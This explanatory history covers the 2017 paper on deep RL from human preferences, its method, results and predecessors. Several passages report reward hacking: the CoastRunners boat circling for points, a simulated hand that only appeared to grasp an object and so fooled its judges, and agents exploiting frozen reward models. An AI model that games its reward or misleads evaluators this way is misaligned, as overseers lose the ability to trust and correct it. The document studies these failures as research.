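# How the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was received, and how it came to be seen as the origin of RLHF

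## Training by reward and the difficulty of writing the reward

In June 2017, six researchers from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind released a paper about training a computer program towards a goal that nobody has written down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which was better, and used the answers to train programs that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. None of the experiments involved language, but researchers now routinely cite the paper as the starting point of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says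 the paper demonstrated an approach that has since become the predominant way of aligning large language models, that is, of making them do what their developers or users intend.

The researchers wanted to replace the reward function. Without knowing this, it makes little sense to ask whether anyone in 2017 foresaw the rise of RLHF, or whether this paper deserves the credit for it.

### Reinforcement learning

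Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Lambert's example is a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At each step the system (the *agent*) reads the temperature, say 65°F, and turns the heater on or off. It then receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The part of the system that chooses between on and off is the *policy*. The rule that sets the reward is the *reward function*, and in ordinary RL a person writes it in advance.

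At the start, the policy is close to random and the temperature swings widely. The training algorithm then raises the probability of choices that led to reward and lowers the probability of others. After many rounds, the policy settles near a sensible rule of turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it. The designer did not program this rule, only the scoring.

In symbols, RL looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

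$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (the temperature), $a_t$ is the action, $r$ is the reward function, and $T$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible runs. The algorithm changes $\pi$ but not $r$. It has no access to what the designer meant, so even successful training does not correct any gap between the designer's intention and $r$.

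In *deep* RL the policy is a neural network, which can take in far more than a thermometer reading.

### Why games and simulated robots

In 2017 the standard source of richer input was old video games. Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling had introduced *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), software that connects a learning program to hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explained that the games make good tests because they vary enough to require general competence, people find them interesting and hard, and an independent party made them, so experimenters could not design them to favor their own methods. The agent generally sees the screen and gets no information specific to the game. By then hundreds of papers had used the platform, and its best-known success was the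 Deep Q-Network, the first algorithm to reach human-level play in a large fraction of the games.

The equivalent for movement was MuJoCo (short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact"), a physics simulator that calculates how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch something. In *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics*, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) attribute its appeal to simulating contact accurately while often running much faster than real time. According to *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021), several deep RL groups used MuJoCo in 2015 to make simple simulated bodies walk and run, and the next year a benchmark called rllab standardised such tasks. Many of these tasks went into OpenAI Gym, a popular toolkit of test environments. The bodies include Hopper (one leg), HalfCheetah (two) and Ant (four), and the task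 is usually to move forward. In *DeepMind Control Suite* (January 2018), Tassa, Doron and colleagues called Gym's collection the "de-facto benchmark" for this kind of control.

The 2017 paper used conventional tests, which were also convenient because each already had a reward function. A game has a score, and a simulated runner earns reward for forward speed. Christiano and colleagues could hide this reward from the agent, train it on human choices instead, and then use the hidden reward to measure how well the agent performed.

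### The boat that went in circles

A ready-made score can still be the wrong thing to maximise. Machado and colleagues noted that in some Atari games an agent can pile up points by looping through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal. The best-known case is a boat race, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

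In the game, CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The OpenAI team assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

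The failure came from the reward rather than the learning, and DeepMind (2020) analysed it as a case of *reward shaping*, the practice of adding small rewards along the way because a single reward at the finish is hard to learn from. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the added reward is *potential-based*. Roughly, every position has a value, and the agent gains reward when it moves to a better position and loses the same amount when it moves back, so a full circle adds no net reward. The targets in CoastRunners gave reward on every lap, which made circling the best policy.

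Rewarding progress along the course could fix this one game, but in general such fixes are harder than they sound. When Tassa and colleagues built the Control Suite, a set of simple physics tasks such as swinging up a pendulum or catching a ball in a cup, they found it "surprisingly easy" to write tasks that an agent could solve by "cheats". They ran a variety of learning agents against every task and revised the design until the exploits stopped. They added that the Atari games had gone through more than ten person-years of testing.

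For other tasks, it is not clear how to begin writing a reward. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. Even a reward for a backflip is awkward to write. In OpenAI's post announcing the paper, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray printed one that had taken them two hours. It multiplies backward rotation by a weighted sum of terms for height, joint movement and backward slide. The robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than one trained from human judgements.

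Researchers already had ways to avoid writing a reward. A person can demonstrate the task, and the system can copy the demonstration or infer a reward from it. This fails when people cannot perform the task, as with controlling a robot that has many joints and a body very different from a human's. A person can also watch the system and give the reward directly, but deep RL systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and scoring all of it by hand would take far too much human time. Clark and Amodei nevertheless suspected that, for the boat, "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have been enough. The open problem was how to train deep RL systems with so little feedback.

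### What *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* asked for

Amodei had helped to pose that problem six months before the boat post. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out a research agenda on accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by a wrong objective, a careless learning process or another engineering error. Olah (2016) announced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The group wanted questions that machine learning researchers could start experimenting on at once.

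"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five safety problems. The robot should not knock over a vase to clean faster (negative side effects). It should not disable its vision to earn a reward for seeing no mess (reward hacking). It should throw out stray candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones, even though it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything (scalable oversight). It may experiment with mopping strategies but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). What it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

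The 2017 paper grew out of the oversight question. A designer may recognise a good result but be unable to check for it often. For the cleaning robot, the real test might be how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking at the office in detail, while the test that can be run often is whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the agent its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions, and training a model to predict the reward on the rest. They proposed starting with a balancing pole or a swinging pendulum, with the reward given on a random 10 percent of episodes. Next came Atari games, where the agent might request the reward at a few well-chosen moments, such as the frames in which an enemy ship blows up. After that they proposed a task with a more complex reward, such as robot locomotion, where a human could supply the reward directly if learning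 was efficient enough.

A year later, the 2017 paper carried out a good part of this programme on Atari games and simulated locomotion. The main difference was that people compared clips, whereas in the 2016 plan they supplied rewards. Amodei, who was at Google Brain in 2016, and Paul Christiano, who was then at UC Berkeley, co-wrote both papers.

The 2016 text is mostly about machines that act in the world, and its oversight experiments do not include text generation. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems which only output a recommendation to a user, such as speech systems, had relatively limited potential to cause harm. They also expected a good solution to help RL in general, "independent of its relevance to safety".

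### RLHF for a language model

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Predicting the next word on a web page is a different aim from answering a request helpfully, and nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so the difficulty is the same as with the scrambled egg. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out a recipe in three steps, and OpenAI (2022) said at ChatGPT's launch that it had trained the new model by the same methods:

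1. People write good answers to a range of requests. The developers fine-tune the model on these examples, which means training it further so that its own answers come to resemble them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. From the rankings the developers train a second network, the reward model, which takes an answer and returns a number. A higher number means that people are more likely to prefer that answer.
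3. The developers apply RL. The language model answers more requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher.

In the terms used for the thermostat, the request is the state, the answer is the action, the language model is the policy, and the reward model replaces the hand-written rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* argues that rankings are better than marks out of ten because a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph but can reliably say which of two is better.

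Researchers who trace RLHF back to 2017 mean the reward model and the RL training against it. The 2017 paper has no counterpart to the written example answers now used in RLHF, and its agents began by acting at random. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games", and the 2017 paper is the first one they cited for it. Lambert now treats RLHF as only one component of "post-training", alongside fine-tuning on examples and a newer kind of RL on problems whose answers a computer can check.

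### The six authors

Three of the paper's six authors did the work at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, and three at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. Christiano, the first author, and Amodei, the last, had both joined OpenAI by 2017. The third OpenAI author was Tom Brown. The preprint lists no employer for him, while the version in the proceedings of NIPS, a machine learning conference, lists Google Brain and notes that he did the work while at OpenAI. The DeepMind authors were Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

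Both laboratories announced the paper as safety research. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) presented it as the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety. In OpenAI's post, Amodei, Christiano and Ray called it representative of the safety team's work and invited readers to join. The paper itself, however, opens by arguing that deep RL had succeeded in domains with a well-specified reward, and that overcoming the need for one "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". It raises worries about AI systems with the wrong objectives in the second paragraph, citing *Concrete Problems*.

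## What the 2017 paper did and what it found

Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks side by side, a policy and a reward model. The reward model took in what the agent saw and did at a given step and returned a number, the predicted reward. It learned to give higher numbers to behaviour that people preferred, and the policy learned to maximise the predicted reward. In the abstract for NIPS, Christiano and colleagues described this as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

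### Three processes at once

The policy is trained with ordinary RL, except that the reward at each step comes from the reward model instead of the game. The researchers used standard algorithms, A2C ("advantage actor-critic") for Atari and TRPO ("trust region policy optimization") for the robots. Both are *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly so that actions with better results become more likely. The team preferred these methods because the reward model keeps changing during training, and policy gradient methods had already worked with changing rewards in other research. They kept nearly all the settings that worked for ordinary RL, but adjusted TRPO's bonus for acting somewhat randomly, because an agent that explores too little may not respond when its reward changes.

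While the policy trains, a second process takes pairs of clips from its behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The system discards the pairs that the person can't judge and stores the other answers in a database. A third process trains the reward model to predict the stored answers. All three processes run continuously, so the policy keeps receiving updated versions of the reward model.

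People first compared clips of an untrained policy moving at random. These clips made up 500 of the comparisons in an Atari run and a quarter of those for a robot. People were then asked for comparisons less and less often. For Atari, the rate was roughly proportional to $5{,}000{,}000/(T+5{,}000{,}000)$, where $T$ is the number of steps so far, so it fell to half its starting value after 5 million steps and a tenth after 45 million. This schedule gave the agent a usable reward model early and saved some questions for behaviour that only a trained agent produces. Because the agent's behaviour changed during training, the Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers.

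The researchers also had to remove other clues about the task. In the usual versions of these environments, an episode ends when the robot falls over or the player dies, which reveals something about the goal, so they removed these signals. They also blacked out the Atari score, the count of enemy ships in the shooting game BeamRider and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro, because a network could have read the reward directly from the display.

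### From choices to a reward

RL needs a reward at every step, but a person judges a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues connected the two by assuming that people tend to choose the clip with the larger total reward, and that they do so more reliably as the gap grows:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1,a_t^1)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^2,a_t^2)}$$

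Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$, and $\hat r$ is the reward model. The left side is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. For Atari, the reward model's input was the last four frames, without the action. This equation is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

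Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 over the first clip and 2 over the second. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^2}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 0.73$$

Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the gap is so large that the formula implies they would almost never err. The researchers therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same two laboratories, gives the adjusted probability as $0.9\hat P+0.05$, which lowers the 73 percent in the example to about 71 percent.

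Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\text{answers}}\Big(\mu(1)\log p+\mu(2)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, so $1-p$ is the probability for the second, and the sum runs over all the stored answers. The label $\mu$ records the answer. It puts a weight of 1 on the preferred clip and 0 on the other, or a half on each for a tie. For the clips with sums of 3 and 2, the possible answers give these losses:

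| The person's answer | $\mu(1),\ \mu(2)$ | Loss, plain formula | Loss with the 10 percent allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 1, 0 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Second clip is better | 0, 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Tie | ½, ½ | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Can't tell | not stored | none | none |

If the person picks the first clip, which the reward model already scored higher, training slightly widens the gap between the two sums. If the person picks the second clip, training narrows the gap, and under the plain formula this adjustment is almost three times as strong. A tie also narrows the gap, but by less.

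The allowance matters most when the two clips' reward sums are far apart. If the sums differ by 10 and the person picks the lower clip, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 and a large correction to the reward model. With the allowance, the loss is about 3 and the correction is almost zero, so training treats the answer as a probable mistake.

Comparisons between clips don't fully determine the reward. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers therefore rescaled the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy used it. The size of the difference in reward between two clips is also hard to learn. As Ibarz and colleagues pointed out, the result of a comparison is the same whether a clip worth 10 loses to one worth 11 or to one worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference between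 11 and 100 only if other comparisons happen to link those clips.

### Why comparisons, and which ones

Having people score each clip would have avoided that problem, but Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons, mainly because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, especially on the robot tasks. They also tested the choice by training reward models on each clip's exact total reward, which is better information than any human score. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in scale, which makes the exact number hard to predict. In Atari, where the team had already reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

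Clip length was also a compromise. Judging a single frame takes a person almost as long as judging a short clip, because most of the time goes into working out what is happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time increases in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range. When they replaced clips with single frames on the robot tasks, performance differed greatly, and they judged that matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons.

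To get more from each question, the researchers used an *ensemble*, generally of three reward models, each trained on its own random resample of the database. The policy received the average of their normalised outputs. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winner of every pair, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. A human answer probably adds little when the models already agree.

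Asking about the most uncertain pairs is a sensible idea, but it did not clearly help. The researchers called it a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. In later Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found it slower than random choice and no more effective, and dropped the ensemble. Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system independently, also chose clips at random, and suggested that focusing on uncertain pairs may over-represent strange behaviour at the expense of common situations. Rahtz's version also left out the 10 percent allowance and the declining rate of questions, but still learned Pong from synthetic feedback and a driving task from human feedback. So the core of the method was the loop between policy, person and reward model, and several of the refinements were optional.

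### Results on simulated robots

The first experiments used eight simulated robotics tasks from OpenAI Gym. Six involved a jointed body or arm (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant and Reacher), and the other two involved a pendulum that should point upwards. The researchers compared an agent trained on 700 human comparisons with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 pieces of synthetic feedback, and with agents trained by ordinary RL on the real reward.

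Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the human feedback, but because time was short, one of the paper's authors gave it for the Reacher and Cheetah tasks. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour. Their instructions told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and explained how to judge each task. For Hopper, the first priority was that the middle of the robot should move right, and height was used only to break ties. For Reacher, the tip of the arm should stay near a red dot. A clip in which it stayed at a medium distance was better than one in which it was close half the time and far away the rest.

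Guidance this detailed comes close to stating the reward function in words. This was deliberate, because the tests measured whether comparisons could convey a known goal to the agent. The goals were also simple, with rewards that were low-order formulas in positions, distances and speeds. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks alone. They had also removed a penalty for using large forces at the joints, because a person watching a video cannot see those forces.

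With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, the four-legged robot, where they did significantly better. The instructions for Ant told people to give priority to standing upright. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the human preference guided the robot better.

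With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the largest number used, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward, even though the comparisons contained no information that the real reward lacked. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model had accidentally shaped the reward by learning to reward both success and whatever usually comes just before it, which makes success easier to find. In the conference version, they added that small differences in reward scale or in the bonus for randomness might be responsible. A NIPS reviewer remained unconvinced by the shaping explanation, but Rahtz's reproduction of the paper offers some support for it. Even with synthetic feedback, his Pong reward model seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, which earns nothing in the game.

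The paper compares single runs with human feedback to averages of several runs with synthetic feedback, five for the robots and three for Atari. The human curve for Hopper is also irregular because one contractor departed from the schedule. Deep RL at the time could give very different results when researchers repeated the same experiment. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz described restarting a job that had worked, in which an agent moves a dot to the middle of a square, and seeing it succeed in only one of three new attempts. A modest gap between a single human run and a synthetic average, like many of those in the paper, could therefore be luck. The broader finding that agents can learn from human choices is safer, since it held on many different tasks.

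### Results on Atari games

The Atari experiments covered seven games and used 5,500 human comparisons for each, which took up to about five hours of human time. Contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging clips from it, because short clips of an unfamiliar game are hard to follow. They were told to judge only what happened on screen and ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

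The paper lists 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons for Atari, which looks like a mistake carried over from the robotics experiments. Its discussion of the results refers to 3,300, and Ibarz and colleagues list scores for 5,500 and 3,300. The table combines those scores with Christiano and colleagues' descriptions of the synthetic runs.

| Game | Score with 5,500 synthetic comparisons | Score with 3,300 | Compared with ordinary RL on the game score |
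|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 800 | Near in the end, but slower |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,000 | Near in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never equal |
| Space Invaders | not listed | not listed | Never equal, though often past the first level |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Difficult for both |

On most games, human feedback did as well as the same amount of synthetic feedback or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggested three possible reasons: people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run judged differently, and the comparisons arrived in bursts, so too many covered the same stage of play.

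The follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues gives reason to doubt that mistakes were the main cause. They measured error rates of 5 to 10 percent among their own contractors and found that errors at that rate did little harm in most games. They also found that people sometimes taught a different goal from the one in the game. In Pong and Breakout, their annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit.

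In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human choices outperformed the one trained on the actual score. The player has to overtake other cars, and A2C rarely does this by chance, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Synthetic feedback has the same problem because it rates two clips without overtaking as equally bad, but human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. Leike and colleagues, announcing the work for DeepMind, called the Enduro result superhuman.

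The clearest failure was Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level. It eventually did well with synthetic feedback, so the problem lay somewhere in the human comparisons, and the researchers suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout". For Breakout, this is harsher than the paper's account of the synthetic runs, in which the agent improved substantially and could reach 50 points with enough comparisons.

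Some of the weak scores may have been due more to the RL algorithm than to learning from preferences. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced A2C with a descendant of the Deep Q-Network and used 6,800 synthetic comparisons, the score rose from 20 to 100 in Breakout and from 0 to 1,600 in Enduro, but fell from 10,000 to 3,000 in BeamRider. The choice of algorithm evidently made a large difference, although the comparison does not isolate its effect because the amount of feedback and other details also differed.

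### Behaviour with no score to check against

The method was meant to teach behaviours that have no score. To test this, the researchers chose three and gave the feedback themselves.

With 900 comparisons, they taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took less than an hour, during which, according to OpenAI, the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience because the simulator ran much faster than real time. With 800 comparisons, also in under an hour, they taught the two-legged Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. In the racing game Enduro, where the goal is normally to pass other cars, they taught the car to stay level with them instead. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, it drove almost exactly alongside other cars for much of an episode, but had trouble when the scenery changed.

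The only evidence for these results is a description and a set of videos, since there was no score to report. The judges also knew how the system worked, unlike the contractors. Rahtz successfully repeated the Enduro experiment in about two and a half hours, using a version with a time limit so that the weather stayed the same. In the notes to the reproduction, Rahtz questioned how much the reward model had generalised. The comparisons eventually covered almost every position a car could take on the road, so the network might largely have memorised which positions were good.

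The backflip was easy to judge from video, but in another experiment, which OpenAI described in its announcement, the video misled the judges. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the judges rewarded this. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see. The reward model had correctly learned the judges' preference for the wrong behavior, so more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced it.

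### What happened when feedback stopped early

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran *ablations*, in which they removed one part at a time and retrained the agents on synthetic feedback, with 700 comparisons for robots and 5,500 for Atari. Apart from the tests of comparisons, clips and ensembles, the most informative ablation was one in which they collected all the feedback at the beginning.

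In Pong, a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. Some agents trained only on early feedback learned not to miss but never learned to score, and their rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. Too little feedback does not explain this, because the Atari agents in this test had about 5,000 comparisons, and 3,300 had been enough to play Pong well when spread over the whole of training.

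This happened because the comparisons came from early in training, when the agent plays almost at random. A reward model trained on clips of that play captures only part of the real reward, and its predictions become unreliable as the policy improves and reaches situations that the clips don't show. Leike and colleagues noted that the predicted reward can be too high in those situations, and that training then pushes the policy toward them. With fresh feedback, a person would see the endless rallies and prefer clips in which the agent wins a point. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

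Ibarz and colleagues tested this more severely. They froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This reward model had been trained on comparisons from the whole run, including skilled play. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than one trained alongside a changing reward model. In three of them (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) it did much worse. The predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, because the new agent had found loopholes that the first agent had not. The researchers saw lasting exploitation of this kind only with frozen reward models. When people kept giving feedback, they could mark down the behavior soon after the agent began to exploit a loophole.

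This is the same kind of failure as the CoastRunners boat's, with a learned reward in place of a written one. Learning the reward from people let them correct it during training, but did not remove the problem.

### The cost, and the authors' own claim

In the first version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor. The run also needed about 5,000 human comparisons, which took roughly five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They argued that reducing the human time much further would gain little, since it already cost about as much as the computing. The conference version leaves this argument out.

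Their figures for the share of behaviour that people had to review also vary. The figure is less than 1 percent in the preprint, but about 0.1 percent in DeepMind's announcement and in the abstract that Christiano and colleagues supplied for the NIPS website. The first figure fits the Atari runs better. Each clip lasted 25 steps, so 5,500 pairs of clips contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.55 percent of a 50-million-step run.

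The system was hard to build, even though runs were cheap. Rahtz expected the reproduction to take three months as a side project, but it took eight and about $850 of computing. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* attributes most of the effort to debugging. One fault, in how the code rescaled rewards and pixels, took a couple of months to find because the reward model's predictions looked fine throughout. OpenAI released RL-Teacher with *Gathering human feedback* to make such work easier. This open-source package included a reward model, an example agent and a web page where people could compare clips. Excluding the agents, it was less than 1,000 lines of Python.

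Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as earlier preference-based RL, and they named the papers they had built on. They described their "key contribution" as making human feedback work with deep RL and teaching agents far more complicated behaviour than anyone had taught this way before. In the conclusion, they claimed to offer the first evidence that such techniques could work with state-of-the-art RL systems at an affordable cost.

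## The view that the paper was an incremental step

Two of the paper's three NIPS reviewers doubted that its contribution was large. In the published reviews, Reviewer 2 described the work as existing systems for learning from human preferences, applied to problems with many more dimensions, and considered the method a trivial extension "without any major difficulties". Reviewer 3 found the paper interesting, clear and technically sound but "rather incremental", and hesitated over accepting it mainly because it was close to earlier preference-based RL. Only Reviewer 1 recommended acceptance outright.

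NIPS accepted the paper but did not give it an award. The three best-paper awards in 2017 went to papers on games with hidden information, such as poker, on a statistical goodness-of-fit test, and on a training method that accounts for variance.

The sceptical reviewers had a good case, because almost every part of the method had appeared in print by 2016, often in papers whose approach Christiano and colleagues said they followed.

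### Preference-based RL before 2017

Preference-based RL grew out of the complaint that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) gave the example of a cancer treatment study whose designers had to assign a number to a patient's death and chose −60. People find it easier to rank outcomes than to score them. Chess commentators, for example, mark a move "!!" (excellent) or "??" (a blunder) without saying how much it changes the chance of winning. Fürnkranz and colleagues built a mathematical framework in which RL needs only such orderings, and in which two behaviours may be equally good or impossible to compare. The interface in the 2017 paper offered both answers, as "tie" and "can't tell". The 2012 system learned to rank the actions available in each state without estimating a reward.

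In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey for a 2013 workshop, Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote that the approach had gained "significant popularity" but that it was still unclear how it related to other kinds of RL.

The loop between policy, person and reward model came from a group at Université Paris-Sud. Christiano and colleagues built on two of its papers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarms of robots in mind. Nobody can easily write a reward for one robot in a swarm, because the goal concerns the whole swarm, and nobody can easily demonstrate the right behaviour either. An expert can still watch and judge, so their system repeated three steps:

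1. The robot demonstrates a behaviour.
2. The expert says whether it is better than the best one so far.
3. The system updates its estimate of what the expert likes, and uses it to choose the next behaviour to demonstrate.

They called the estimate a *utility function*. It did the job of the 2017 reward model, but it was only a weighted sum:

$$J(u)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the share of time the robot spends in the $i$-th kind of situation, and $w_i$ is the weight the system has learned for it. Suppose there are two kinds, "near a wall" with a weight of −1 and "in the open" with a weight of 2. A run that is 60 percent near walls scores −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, and a run that is 20 percent near walls scores −0.2 + 1.6 = 1.4. If the expert prefers the first run, the system has to change the weights.

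Akrour and colleagues tested this on two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a cancer patient. A program stood in for the expert. After about 15 rankings, the system performed as well as one that had learned from an expert's demonstration.

The second paper, *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), added a model of the user's mistakes. The model assumes that users answer at random when two behaviours are equally good, make steadily fewer errors as the gap grows, and make none beyond a certain gap. The 2017 paper differs by assuming that 10 percent of answers are random however wide the gap. In a grid-world test, when the system underrated simulated users' competence, it learned more slowly and kept showing them poor behaviours, which are harder to tell apart, so they made more mistakes. The system needed two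 comparisons on average to balance a pole on a cart and about 15 to keep a bicycle upright. On some tasks it searched for good behaviour with standard RL algorithms, so in 2014 the system was already learning a reward from preferences and applying RL to it.

In both Paris papers, the expert judged whole runs. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (NIPS 2012), arguing that an expert can judge a pair of short snippets more easily than two complete solutions. On three of their four tasks, the clips lasted only 10 or 20 time steps. The system kept a range of guesses about which policy the expert had in mind, drew two of them, and ran both from the same starting point. If the two policies behaved differently enough, the expert chose the better clip. The 2017 system used a similar kind of disagreement to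 select clips for comparison.

Wilson and colleagues found that selecting comparisons carefully sometimes greatly reduced the number needed. On the hill-climbing car task, 50 comparisons chosen by a slower method, which predicted how much each answer would change the system's estimates, worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On two of the four tasks, though, selection barely helped. Their system learned a policy directly, with no reward model, and the "expert" was a program that already had a good policy.

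Researchers had also used human judges before 2017. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches an agent live and rates its actions. The system learns a reward model from these ratings, spreading each rating over the last few actions because people react with a delay.

### The paper that Reviewer 3 had in mind

Reviewer 3 gave "Wirth '16" as an example of work that was too similar. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, described a cycle of four steps: estimate the utility function, improve the policy, collect new behaviour, and ask for new preferences. The resemblance extends to the equations. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, a line of algebra turns the 2017 formula into

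$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Wirth and colleagues scored a candidate utility function partly by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m\,d}}$$

where $d$ is the difference in utility between the preferred and the rejected run, and $m$ sets how steep the curve is. With $m=1$ the two expressions are the same function of the difference. Wirth and colleagues combined theirs with a second term that simply counted correct predictions, weighted so that getting one more comparison right always mattered more than widening a gap.

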